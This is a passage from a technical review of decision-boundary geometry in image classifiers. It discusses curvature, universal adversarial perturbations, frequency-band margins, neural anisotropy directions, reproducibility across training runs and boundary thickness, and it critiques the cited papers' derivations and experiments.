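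At any single boundary point, the overlap would be zero, because the minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and the principal directions are all tangent to it. An overlap can appear only because S pools many images, so a direction perpendicular to the boundary for one image can be a direction in which the boundary curves for another.

Noise inside S also changed LeNet's labels much more often than equally long noise outside it. This supports Fawzi and colleagues' conclusion that S contains the directions to which the network is sensitive, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of curvature. Even if the boundary were perfectly flat, with 0.64 of its normal's length in S, random noise inside S would have a component toward the boundary about three times as large as equally long noise outside S.

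### One region per class

Fawzi and colleagues also found that in CaffeNet, the straight line between two validation images with the same label usually stays in the region with that label. This fits the low value for differences between images, because the line runs along the difference between its endpoints, which has only a small component in the sensitive subspace. To connect two images, their search tries the straight line first. If part of it has another label, the search moves the midpoint back into the region by the smallest change that works, then treats each half the same way.

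Each pair in one set of 1,000 contained a real image and an image of something else that an attack had pushed into the same class. These pairs were connected too, so an adversarial example that the network labels "puma" seems to lie in the same region as real photographs of pumas.

Connectedness is weak evidence of how simple the regions are. In these networks almost any image is close to a region with another label, so when a path leaves its region, a small change can usually bring it back. A region made of thin sheets running through the whole input space could pass the connectedness test as easily as a compact one.

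### Single changes that fool a network on most images

Shared curved directions help to explain why a single perturbation can make a network mislabel most natural images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a method for finding such perturbations, which goes through a set of training images and adds up the small changes needed to move each one to the boundary. The resulting perturbation also fools the network on new images and, to some extent, other networks. Universal perturbations are usually much longer than the minimal perturbation of any one image.

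Flat boundaries can also let a single direction work for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if the arrows from the images to their nearest boundary points all lie close to one m-dimensional subspace, there is a direction along which a step forwards or backwards, with a length proportional to √m times the margin, changes the label of most images. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9. In deep networks m is larger than the number of classes, and the guaranteed length is too large to explain the short universal perturbations that work in practice. Flatness also has trouble explaining universal perturbations for two classes, because one fixed vector moves about half the images away from a flat boundary.

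A boundary that wraps around the image removes this problem, because a step to either side reaches it. Suppose that, in the plane containing the shortest route and a sideways direction, the boundary stays inside a disc of radius R that touches it at its nearest point. A sideways step then changes the label after at most

√(2RD − D²),

where D is the margin. With D = 0.1, this is 1.41 for R = 10, 0.44 for R = 1 and 0.1 for R = 0.1. If the boundary is flat, the step never arrives.

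The theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extends this to a whole set of images. It assumes that every margin is 1 and that a subspace of m dimensions exists in which, for each image, all but a share β of the directions have curvature at least κ toward the image. Then some vector of length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of all but a share δ + β of the images. The second term is the sideways distance to the boundary. The first covers images for which the vector happens to point slightly away from it. Since the vectors in the proof are random members of the subspace, the theorem is also a recipe for making universal perturbations.

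The printed derivation has two errors. The condition for a label change has the opposite sign from the one in the proof, and the second-order expansion omits the factor of ½. Restoring this factor replaces κ with κ/2 in the formula. For κ = 0.5, m = 50 and δ = 0.1, the length increases from 2.1 to 3.4 margins, which does not change the conclusion.

To test the recipe, they built such a subspace for LeNet on CIFAR-10 from the boundary points of 100 training images. Near 1,000 validation images, the average curvature in the subspace was strongly positive as long as the subspace had few dimensions. Random vectors from the subspace changed the network's label for nearly 85% of validation images, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. The original method reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

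Those vectors are long compared with the margin. If random noise has to be about 55 margins long, a fifth of it is 11 margins. By the formula above, a sideways step of 11 margins reaches any boundary whose radius of curvature is below 61 margins, provided the boundary keeps bending at that rate. Gentle curvature is therefore enough if many images share its direction.

Vectors from a subspace built from the boundary normals had lower fooling rates than vectors from the curved subspace. The curved subspace probably contains part of the normals too, but if flat boundaries explained the attack, the subspace built from normals should have worked at least as well. The universal perturbations from the original method also pointed along directions of strongly positive curvature in both CaffeNet and LeNet, although that method does not select for curvature.

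These attacks are also hard to defend against through training because two random vectors from the subspace are nearly perpendicular, so a network that learns to resist one is still vulnerable to others. Different networks share some of these directions. The subspaces of LeNet and NiN partly overlap, and directions computed for CaffeNet mostly had positive curvature in VGG-16 as well.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* follows the logits along such directions for four combinations of network and dataset. For a chosen class, it finds the direction in which the boundary curves most strongly toward images of other classes. Moving images either forwards or backwards along this direction raised the logit of the chosen class until it overtook the others. In NiN, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same pattern worked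 on almost any starting image. Moving images along directions of negative curvature drove them out of the class, while moving them along flat directions had little effect. A single flat boundary cannot produce the two-sided effect, because if moving an image one way brings it closer to the boundary, moving it the opposite way takes it farther from the boundary.

### How much boundary there is

Curvature describes how the boundary bends at a point, but a boundary can also be complicated because it has a large area. Burfitt and colleagues estimate the boundary's (d − 1)-dimensional area within a chosen part of the input space. They use Hermann Weyl's 1939 result that the layer of points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, plus smaller terms that depend on curvature. They estimate the layer's volume by drawing 100,000 random points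 and counting those whose label FGSM can change with a step of size ε.

They sampled three regions: the whole input space, small cubes around the training images, and cubes around boundary points that lie on straight lines between training images of different classes. They trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten networks for each setting. The settings included different rates of dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. They reported no results for the whole input space, where measurement noise made the estimates less informative.

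In the convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it was lowest at a rate of about 0.3, and accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.4. The volume between classes mostly rose with dropout, so it often rose with accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues describe boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy, but their results support this only roughly, and only for the volume near the training images.

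The fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, the volume near the training images was again lowest close to the best dropout rate, but the volume between classes fell as dropout increased under one optimiser and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was highest. Burfitt and colleagues observe that the best accuracy always coincided with a turning point in one of the two curves, but this is weak evidence because both curves are noisy and a turning point in either one counts.

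The volume near the training images is also closely related to the margin. It is the share of slightly noisy training images whose label an FGSM step of size ε can change, which is the error rate under a very weak attack. A network can lower it by moving the boundary away from the data without making the boundary smoother. The margin could also explain why the measured volume grew faster than ε on MNIST, which Burfitt and colleagues suspect is an effect of curvature. A flat boundary would produce the same growth if most sampled points were farther than ε from it, because a wider layer would reach closer to where the points are concentrated.

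### Does curvature cause vulnerability?

There is good evidence that curved decision boundaries make networks vulnerable to universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive the perturbations from the curvature, construct them without the original method, and show that a construction based on flat boundaries is less effective. They tested the fooling rate directly on LeNet, a small network, so the evidence is weaker for modern architectures.

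A network's vulnerability to perturbations tailored to one image depends on the margin, which is the image's distance to the boundary, and not on curvature. Even a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, can have a tiny margin. Near natural images, the boundary commonly curves so that the rival class bulges toward the image. At a given margin, this helps the network, because fewer of the surrounding points belong to the rival class than if the boundary were flat.

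The overlap between curved and vulnerable directions has a simpler explanation. Suppose F depends on an image only through 200 weighted sums of its pixel values. Changes that preserve those sums don't affect F, so the gradient lies in the subspace spanned by the 200 weight vectors, and the Hessian is zero outside it. Minimal perturbations and curved directions therefore lie in the same small subspace, without either causing the other. Real networks fit this description only approximately, as the 0.64 and 0.60 in the table indicate.

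*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* supports this reading. It argues that networks classify images using the same directions along which attacks succeed, so suppressing a network's response to them must reduce accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, however, recommend training networks to suppress the shared positively curved directions. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a network whose F is linear along a direction has no curvature there but can still use the direction to classify. Straightening the boundary therefore need not reduce accuracy the way deleting the response does.

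## How data features and network architecture set the margin in each direction

The decision boundary of a trained network is close to an image in some directions and far away in others. The training images and the network's architecture, meaning the types of layers it has and how they connect, could each determine which directions have a close boundary. Experimenters have tested each factor by changing it while keeping the other fixed.

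### One informative direction among a hundred

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue in *Hold me tight!* that a network builds its boundary only across directions that help to separate the training classes, and that changes in other directions barely affect its output. To test this, they use subspace DeepFool to estimate and compare the margins in a sequence of perpendicular subspaces.

Their first dataset was built so that the direction separating the classes was known. Each point had 100 coordinates. One was +5 or −5 depending on the class, and the other 99 were Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A random rotation then spread the informative coordinate over all the inputs. They trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 500 units on 10,000 such points, and a logistic regression for comparison. The table gives the median margins of 1,000 points, with the 5th and 95th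 percentiles in brackets.

| Directions the perturbation may use | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| All 99 perpendicular directions | 12.4 (4.9–31.6) | 38.3 (36.7–39.9) |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of those 99 | 102 (31–230) | 193 (185–201) |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of all 100 | 27.9 (17.2–80.6) | 12.1 (11.6–12.6) |

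The margins along the informative direction don't fit the stated data. If the classes are at +5 and −5, a boundary midway between them is 5 from each, not 2.5. An off-centre boundary can't explain the difference, because two points with the same noise but opposite classes would be 10 apart along the informative direction. With a linear classifier, their margins in that direction would add up to 10, yet 95% of the logistic regression's margins are at most 2.60. The classes were probably at ±2.5, which would change the strength of the signal but not the contrast between directions.

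The deep network's margin of 102 is about forty times the informative margin, partly because only three directions were allowed. When all 99 uninformative directions are allowed, the median margin is 12.4, five times the informative margin. The network is much less sensitive to these directions, but far from invariant to them. The noise in each point has a typical length of about 10, so a change only slightly longer than the noise can alter the label if it points the right way.

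Logistic regression is not fully invariant either, because noise in a finite sample is never perfectly balanced between the classes. After one training step from zero, the weight on the informative coordinate is proportional to 10,000 × 2.5 = 25,000. On the same scale, each noise weight is a sum of 10,000 random terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 100, and the vector of all 99 has length about 1,000. The margin in the noise directions is then about 25 times the margin in the informative direction, compared with 15 times after full training.

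The last row shows that the contrast depends on the choice of subspaces. It disappears for a random subspace, which nearly always contains a little of the informative direction and so has a moderate margin. The √(d/m) law predicts a margin of about 14 for three random dimensions out of 100. The deep network's margin of 27.9 is higher, but roughly one random subspace in seven would be at least that poorly aligned with the informative direction.

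### Margins by frequency

Nobody knows the informative directions of real photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used directions defined by spatial frequency. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a weighted sum of striped and chequered patterns, ranging from uniform brightness to brightness that alternates at every pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, it uses 1,024 patterns (32 × 32) per colour channel. The patterns are mutually perpendicular, so they form another set of axes for pixel space.

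If we arrange the patterns in a square table, with the coarsest at the top left and the finest at the bottom right, a small window sliding down the diagonal picks out one frequency band after another. The windows covered 8 × 8 patterns for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 16 × 16 for ImageNet. (The printed formula includes only the patterns on the diagonal itself, which would make the subspaces much smaller, but all bands have equal dimension either way, so their margins are comparable.)

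LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet had small margins in the low frequencies and large margins in the high ones, while DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 had much more even margins across the spectrum. For each dataset, the other convolutional networks tested, such as VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, had similar profiles. Margins were also nearly the same for training and test images. When a random set of perpendicular directions replaced the DCT, the differences between subspaces vanished, as expected if each random subspace mixes all frequencies.

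These profiles alone don't show what causes them. Convolutional networks might respond weakly to high frequencies regardless of the data, or high frequencies in MNIST and ImageNet might contain little information useful for classification.

### Flipping the spectrum

To tell the two explanations apart, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image. They computed the DCT, reversed the table of coefficients horizontally and vertically, and transformed back. The flipped images look like fine-grained static to a person. The flip only exchanges perpendicular axes, so it preserves the distance between any two images and loses no information. The researchers then trained the same architectures on the flipped images.

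The margin profile also flipped on MNIST and ImageNet, with small margins now in the high frequencies, although it was not an exact mirror image. The original CIFAR-10 profile was already even, so there was little to flip. The table gives the test accuracy on each version.

| Network | Dataset | Original | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 89.39% | 87.42% |
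| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.05% | 88.67% |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.15% | 68.12% |

The ImageNet gap is partly a matter of training time, because the flipped run stopped after 68 of 90 planned epochs.

The result of this experiment is predictable for a fully connected network. If the first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian numbers and training uses stochastic gradient descent, rotating or reflecting all the data rotates or reflects the learned first-layer weights in the same way, so the margins must flip exactly, on average over random starts. Convolutional layers break this symmetry because each filter covers only a small patch of neighbouring pixels, so the experiment is a real test for convolutional networks. Any departure from an exact flip must come from the architecture, apart from chance and differences in training.

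### Removing frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also removed features from CIFAR-10 by keeping only the 16 × 16 lowest-frequency patterns, a quarter of the total, and trained DenseNet-121 on this low-pass version. The network had very large margins in the high frequencies. In the highest band, 95% of test images had margins above 5.05, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 23 steps out of 255. The network still classified 89.67% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about three points less than a network trained on the original data.

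The reverse transfer, from ordinary CIFAR-10 to low-pass images, failed. DenseNet-121 classified only 27.45% of the low-pass images correctly, compared with 46.99% for ResNet-18 and 61.40% for VGG-19. Removing an image's high frequencies changes it in the high-frequency directions, and this moved most images across the DenseNet's boundaries in those directions, even though a person would see only a slight blur.

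A network can also lose such boundaries after building them. When the ordinary DenseNet-121 trained for a few more epochs on low-pass images at a low learning rate, its high-frequency margins grew in the same way, and it reached 90.79% accuracy on the original test images. A linear classifier would keep its old high-frequency weights, because images with no component in a direction don't change its weights in that direction, except that the weights would shrink slowly if the training penalised large weights. In a convolutional network, the same small filters process all frequencies, so updates made for low frequencies probably change the response to high ones.

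In a longer version, they trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass images and high-pass images, which kept only the 16 × 16 finest patterns. Its accuracy was 86.59% on the low-pass images and 57.29% on the high-pass images. After 30 more epochs on low-pass images only, accuracy on the high-pass images fell to 10.01%, which is chance. The high-frequency boundaries near the low-pass images also disappeared, although they had not reduced accuracy on those images. Another 30 epochs on the mixture restored the boundaries and raised high-pass accuracy to 59.11%.

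### What these interventions establish about cause

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the information in the data causes the margins. Their flipping experiment supports much of this. When they moved the content of the images but kept the architecture and training method the same, the small margins moved too, so the margin profile cannot be a fixed property of convolutional networks.

Their stronger claim is that networks build boundaries only where the training data have discriminative features. But networks don't necessarily build boundaries wherever such features exist. When they removed the 14 × 14 lowest-frequency patterns from MNIST and trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, it reached 98.71% accuracy, so the high frequencies are almost sufficient to recognise a digit. Yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST make little use of these frequencies and have large margins there. A large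 margin in a band therefore means that the network doesn't rely on that band, though the band may still be informative.

The interventions also change variation and class information together. Most of the variation between natural images is in the low frequencies, so flipping or filtering the spectrum moves or removes both. The informative coordinate in the synthetic data also varied more than any noise coordinate. A network that placed its boundary across the directions of largest variation, whether or not they were informative, might give the same results in all these tests. The CIFAR-10 results are evidence against this, since its images also vary mostly in the low frequencies but the margins are fairly even. A cleaner test would use data that varies least in the informative direction.

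### Equally easy data that networks find hard

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, used data of this kind to study architecture. Each input is a 32 × 32 grey image equal to +v or −v, depending on its class, plus Gaussian noise in all directions perpendicular to v. The vector v has length 1, while noise at a level of 3 per direction has a typical length of 96, but a flat boundary perpendicular to v still separates the classes perfectly. For each of many choices of v, taken from the striped patterns of the Fourier transform, they generated 10,000 training images and trained a new network.

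All these datasets are equally hard in principle, because each is a rotated copy of the others. Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly for every direction v and noise level. LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 did well for some directions and poorly for others. All but LeNet reached nearly 100% training accuracy in every case, so where these networks did poorly on the test images, they had memorised the noise.

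Logistic regression can't fail this way. A linear classifier in 1,024 dimensions can separate about 2,000 randomly labelled points but not 10,000, so it can fit the training set only by using v. A deep network has enough weights to fit the labels in many ways, and its architecture and training determine which one it reaches. Failures became rarer with less noise, and with no noise every network except LeNet generalised in all directions. More training data also made failures rarer, and with enough samples ResNet-18 generalised in all directions.

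### How pooling creates a preference

Removing all the pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, made the networks' accuracy roughly equal across frequencies. The networks have more weights without pooling, so excess capacity alone can't explain the memorising. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues identify two ways in which pooling favours some directions.

Pooling can destroy information. Suppose a layer replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels in a row with their average. An alternating pattern of +1 and −1 averages to zero, so no later layer can recover it. Other fine patterns survive but overlap with coarser ones. A wave with three cycles every eight pixels shrinks to 38% of its amplitude and takes the same form as a wave with one cycle every eight pixels, which keeps 92%. If v is the finer wave, noise from the coarser one masks it. When signal and noise are equally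 strong before pooling, the best possible accuracy afterwards is 66% if the finer wave is the signal and 99% if the coarser one is.

Their theorem gives this best accuracy for any linear pooling layer. The printed version has two wrong constants. It omits a scaling factor from the signal but keeps it in the noise, and it halves the distance between each class and the dividing line. The two errors cancel when the layer pools by four, and neither changes the ranking of directions.

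Pooling can also slow down learning without destroying information. In a simplified network where a stack of filters precedes the pooling, the filters could amplify the informative pattern and suppress everything else, so every direction is learnable. But the speed of training depends on the ratio

ε²m(v)² / (σ²m_max²),

where ε is the signal strength, σ the noise strength, m(v) the fraction of the pattern that pooling lets through and m_max the largest such fraction for any pattern. If the ratio is small, the loss changes most steeply along weights that respond to noise. Training then oscillates along those weights and makes slow progress on the useful one. For the two waves above, with ε = σ, the ratio is about 0.85 for the coarser and 0.15 for the finer. In real networks too, the number of training steps needed depended on the direction, even at low noise.

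### Finding the preferred directions before training

Frequency is a convenient set of axes but not necessarily the right one for a given architecture. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from the one in which the network separates data most readily to the one in which it does so least. Training a network for every candidate direction would take far too long, and random candidates reveal nothing, since nearly all of them give the same accuracy. They therefore compute the NADs from untrained networks:

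1. Draw random initial weights for the architecture, as at the start of training.
2. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input, at one arbitrary input.
3. Repeat for many draws and apply principal component analysis to the collected gradients.

The first component is the direction in which untrained networks have the steepest slopes on average, and it becomes the first NAD. To separate two classes along v, a network needs a substantial slope along v. If the average squared slope along v is 0.01, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared slope of 1 or more, so few starting points are near a solution. This argument is a heuristic. A bound on how fast the slope changes during training also involves the mixed second derivatives with respect to the weights and the input, but for most networks these derivatives gave very similar directions.

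The NAD paper uses finite differences with a step of 100, far larger than any pixel value, because exact gradients gave no meaningful results. It suggests that the large step may hide small-scale fluctuations. The NADs therefore describe how an untrained network responds to very large changes, and the choice of step is part of their definition, as it is for the curvature of ReLU networks.

Logistic regression and ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no preferred directions, since their average squared slope is provably the same in every direction. When trained, a fully connected network with three hidden layers generalised perfectly for all its neural anisotropy directions (NADs). The convolutional networks generalised steadily worse from the first NAD to the last, although their performance had not declined steadily from low to high frequency. The decline across NADs began earliest and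 was steepest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, the two that do best on photographs. NADs also differ between architectures. ResNet-18's combine many regularly spaced frequencies, and DenseNet-121's do not run in order from coarse to fine.

### Do the preferences matter on real images?

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced each training image's components along two consecutive NADs, in all three colour channels, with values of ±0.05 that encoded its label. A network could fit the training set from these values alone, but they were absent from the test images. A ResNet-18 had very low test accuracy when the values were along the first NADs, but generalised almost as if they weren't there when they were along the last ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a network uses features in the order of its NADs and stops once it can separate the training data.

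They also reversed the order of the NAD components in all CIFAR-10 images, which is the same operation as the frequency flip but along different axes. Training error was still near zero, but test accuracy fell significantly for all the convolutional networks. The frequency flip had lowered the test accuracy of such networks by only one or two percentage points. Both operations preserve every distance between images, so the drop in accuracy depends on how well the data line up with the architecture.

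The planted clue helps explain the MNIST result. If several sets of features could each separate the training data, the images alone don't determine which set the network uses, and the boundary will be close in the directions the architecture favours. However, the planted-clue experiment didn't measure margins, and a clue that identifies the class perfectly is an extreme case.

### The link to linearized networks

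Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, gave the NADs a firmer theoretical basis. A linearized network replaces the true output by a first-order approximation in the weights around their starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇_θ f(x; θ₀).

The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the image, and for some infinitely wide networks it is exact throughout training. According to theory, such a model generally learns a target function g more easily when g has a larger alignment with the network. This alignment is defined as the squared length of the average of g(x)∇_θ f(x; θ₀) over the inputs x.

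When g(x) = u·x and the inputs are standard Gaussian noise, the alignment becomes

‖E[∇²_{x,θ} f(x; θ₀)] u‖²,

where E is the average over inputs and ∇²_{x,θ} f is the table of mixed derivatives. The step uses a property of Gaussian inputs: the average of a function times u·x equals the function's average slope along u. The directions that are easiest for the linearized model are therefore the ones that this averaged table stretches most. These are the same objects that the 2020 heuristic had pointed to, with an average over inputs in place of a single arbitrary one.

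The theorem covers only the linearized model, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested its predictions on real networks. Convolutional networks were more accurate on directions with high alignment than on those with low alignment, as predicted, and they were much more accurate than their linearized versions. On another series of tasks, which paired CIFAR-10 images with labels built from the functions that the linearized model can represent most easily, the full and linearized networks again ranked the tasks in the same order, but the linearized ones were more accurate. The approximation can therefore rank tasks by difficulty but can't predict how accurate a network will be on them.

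### Do two training runs produce the same boundary?

If architecture shapes the boundary, two networks of the same design should have similar boundaries even when they start from different random weights. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They took three random training images, drew the plane through them, and compared the labels that two networks assigned to 2,500 points in and just around the part of the plane between the images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which the networks agree, averaged over 500 planes.

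*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* also reports how often runs of the same architecture gave the same predictions on the real test images and on altered copies, such as rotated or blurred ones.

| Architecture | Test images | Altered test images | Points in planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
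| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.5% |

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses self-attention to update each patch with information from all the others. MLP-Mixer also uses patches but combines them with fully connected layers.

Convolutional networks had very similar decision regions, whether they had skip connections, like ResNets, or not, like VGG. The regions of the transformer, the Mixer and a fully connected network differed clearly from those of the convolutional networks and from one another. The fully connected network's regions were the most fragmented.

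Some of these differences reflect accuracy, since less accurate networks have more room to disagree. The transformer, which had only six layers, classified 75.5% of test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for ResNet-18. But if the transformers in the table also had 75.5% accuracy, two runs that agree on 86.9% of test images must give the same wrong label to at least 11% of them, which is nearly half of each run's mistakes.

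The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects the score. ResNet-18 scored 79.8% with Adam, 83.7% with stochastic gradient descent and 87.2% with the addition of SAM, a procedure that favours weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. This range is wider than the gap of about three points between ResNet-18 and VGG under stochastic gradient descent. Student networks trained on a teacher network's outputs also had decision regions closer to the teacher's than the same students trained normally.

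The score describes the boundary on a much larger scale than the margin. CIFAR-10 images are typically more than ten units apart, so a grid of 50 by 50 points over such a plane has gaps of over 0.2, about twice an ordinary network's margin. The planes also run along differences between images, and Fawzi and colleagues found that these differences have only small components along the sensitive directions. Two networks with a score of 90% can therefore have quite different nearest boundaries.

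### Width, label noise and regions far from the data

The number of filters per layer also affects how repeatable a boundary is. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s whose width k ranged from 1 to the standard 64, and gave a random wrong label to 20% of the training images. Test error peaked around k = 10, where the network is just large enough to fit most of the training labels. Near this width, the regions in the planes broke into many small pieces that differed from run to run. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer pieces and agreed more often between runs. The same changes were much weaker with clean labels.

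They also measured the distance from training images to the boundary in random directions. This distance grew from k = 10 upwards, even for mislabelled images, which the wide networks had fitted to their wrong labels. Random-direction distances depend on the margin but are far larger than it, so their growth suggests but does not directly show that wider networks have larger margins.

Architecture seems to have more influence on the predicted labels away from real images. In planes through images of uniformly random pixels, each network gave almost every point one of a few labels. DenseNet-121 labelled them all "bird", while the transformer used "frog" or "automobile". Planes through CIFAR-10 images with shuffled pixels showed a similar pattern. Somepalli and colleagues prove that a network whose output varies slowly must be almost constant over most of the input space, but the theorem probably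 doesn't apply to ordinary networks. If a class probability falls by half within a distance of 0.1, as it does near many CIFAR-10 images, the theorem's bound on the probability of a large deviation is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The uniform labels still need another explanation.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The frequency profiles and the neural anisotropy directions (NADs) come from convolutional networks and a few simpler ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues left transformers for future work. Later studies compare transformers with convolutional networks by frequency, but they don't measure the margin in each frequency band.

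*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) tested three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, on frequency-filtered adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracy dropped even at low and middle frequencies, unlike that of convolutional networks. Perturbations from four common attacks therefore fool transformers mostly through their low- and middle-frequency components.

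In a linear classifier, the margin within a frequency band depends on how much of the minimal perturbation lies in that band. If the full margin is D and the part of the minimal perturbation inside the band has length b, the margin within the band is D²/b. With D = 0.1 and a low-frequency part of length 0.09, the rest has length 0.044, so the margin is 0.11 in the low frequencies and 0.23 in the others. Attacks that work through low frequencies thus suggest small low-frequency margins if their perturbations are close to minimal, which those from the usual fixed-size attacks often aren't.

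Self-attention might also contribute to larger margins at high frequencies. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies more with depth. A network that weakens high frequencies needs larger high-frequency changes to alter its output. But training can offset this filtering, as in the simplified pooling network, where earlier filters can amplify what pooling weakens. Larger margins are therefore only an expected tendency, and confirming it would require measuring them in trained transformers.

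### Weighing data against architecture

For ordinary image classifiers, the evidence suggests that the data are the main influence on which frequency bands have small margins. Margin profiles are similar across convolutional architectures trained on the same dataset, but vary when one architecture is trained on different datasets. Results on the flipped datasets also show that the profile changes with the images.

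Architecture has the most influence when the training data can be fit in more than one way. In the NAD experiments, the signal was about 1% as long as the noise, or the training images contained an artificial clue that competed with the real features. The directional failures disappeared when the data were clean or plentiful. Photographs lie between these cases. They contain many partly redundant features, so architecture probably affects which ones a network uses, but nobody has measured how much of a real network's margin profile this accounts for.

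Paiton and colleagues report that the training method affects boundary distance and curvature far more than architecture does, but both of their CIFAR-10 architectures are residual convolutional networks. Somepalli and colleagues found large differences between architecture families but not within the convolutional family, so Paiton and colleagues' conclusion may not extend to other families.

One could use the flipping experiment to compare architectures directly, by training a convolutional network, a transformer and a fully connected network on original and flipped images and measuring how far each network's margin profile departs from an exact mirror image. For the fully connected network this departure must average zero, so any departure measured there would show the size of the measurement error. Any larger departure in the other two networks would measure the influence of their architecture.

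## Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness can differ between two networks that give every input the same label, because it depends on how fast the probabilities change near the boundary as well as on the labels. Margin and curvature depend only on the labels. Yang and colleagues proposed thickness in 2020 as a better guide to robustness than the margin. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 1,300 networks and found thickness to be a good guide only under some conditions.

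### The definition, term by term

Take two inputs, x_r and x_s, that the network assigns to different classes i and j. The points on the straight segment between them are x(t) = t x_r + (1 − t) x_s, where t runs from 0 to 1. The probability gap at each point is

g(x) = p_i(x) − p_j(x).

It is close to 1 where the network is sure of class i, 0 where the two classes tie, and close to −1 where the network is sure of class j. Now choose two limits, α and β, between −1 and 1. The thickness along the segment is the total length of the stretches on which g lies between α and β, and boundary thickness is the average of this length over many pairs of inputs:

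Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ × ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ].

Here E is the average over pairs, and 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The integral is the share of the segment where g lies within the limits, and multiplying by ‖x_r − x_s‖ turns that share into a length. If two inputs are 2 apart and g lies within the limits on 15% of the segment, the thickness for that pair is 0.3.

The measured thickness depends heavily on how one chooses the pairs. Yang and colleagues take a random training image as x_r and make x_s by attacking that image toward a randomly chosen wrong class. Pairs of training images from different classes need no attack, and in their tests they gave the same ranking of networks. The thicknesses were much larger, though, because a line between two images usually crosses the boundary at a slant. If the boundary is flat and the line is 60 degrees from the perpendicular,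 the measured thickness doubles.

A line between two images can also cross the boundary several times. Suppose g falls evenly from 1 to −1 along a segment of length 1. It lies between 0 and 0.75 on 37.5% of the segment, and the label changes at a distance of 0.5. If g instead falls, rises and falls again between the same two values, each time three times as steeply, it still lies between 0 and 0.75 on 37.5% of the segment, but the label first changes at a distance of about 0.17. Yang and colleagues prefer adversarial pairs because an attack tends to find the nearest label change.

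With more than two classes, the thickness can also include points far from the boundary between classes i and j. Suppose the segment passes through a region where the network gives a third class a probability of 0.9. There, p_i and p_j differ by at most 0.1, and every point with p_i above p_j adds to the thickness, although the network predicts neither class.

### The measurement

For ordinarily trained networks, Yang and colleagues attack each image with PGD, using 20 steps of size 0.2 and a maximum l2 perturbation of 1.0. They run the network at 128 evenly spaced points on the line between the image and its adversarial example, add up the lengths of the parts where g lies between α = 0 and β = 0.75, and average over 320 images. Because α = 0, this measures only the image's side of the boundary, from the point where the two classes tie to the point where the image's class leads by 0.75.

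They measure lengths after dividing pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.2, so the thicknesses are about five times as large as on the 0-to-1 scale. They don't specify which scale the attack size uses. Kim and colleagues, who use the same method with an attack of size 1, plot thicknesses of up to about 2. Thickness is the length of part of the segment, so it can't exceed the attack size if both are on the same scale. Kim and colleagues therefore probably measure attack size on the 0-to-1 scale and thickness on the rescaled one. An attack of size 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale is about ten times as long as an ordinary CIFAR-10 margin.

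In the published reviews of the paper by Yang and colleagues, one referee asked whether the attack size caps the thickness. It does. Yang and colleagues report that smaller attacks gave smaller thicknesses, but the networks' ranking by thickness stayed the same. For adversarially trained networks, they raised the attack size to 2.0.

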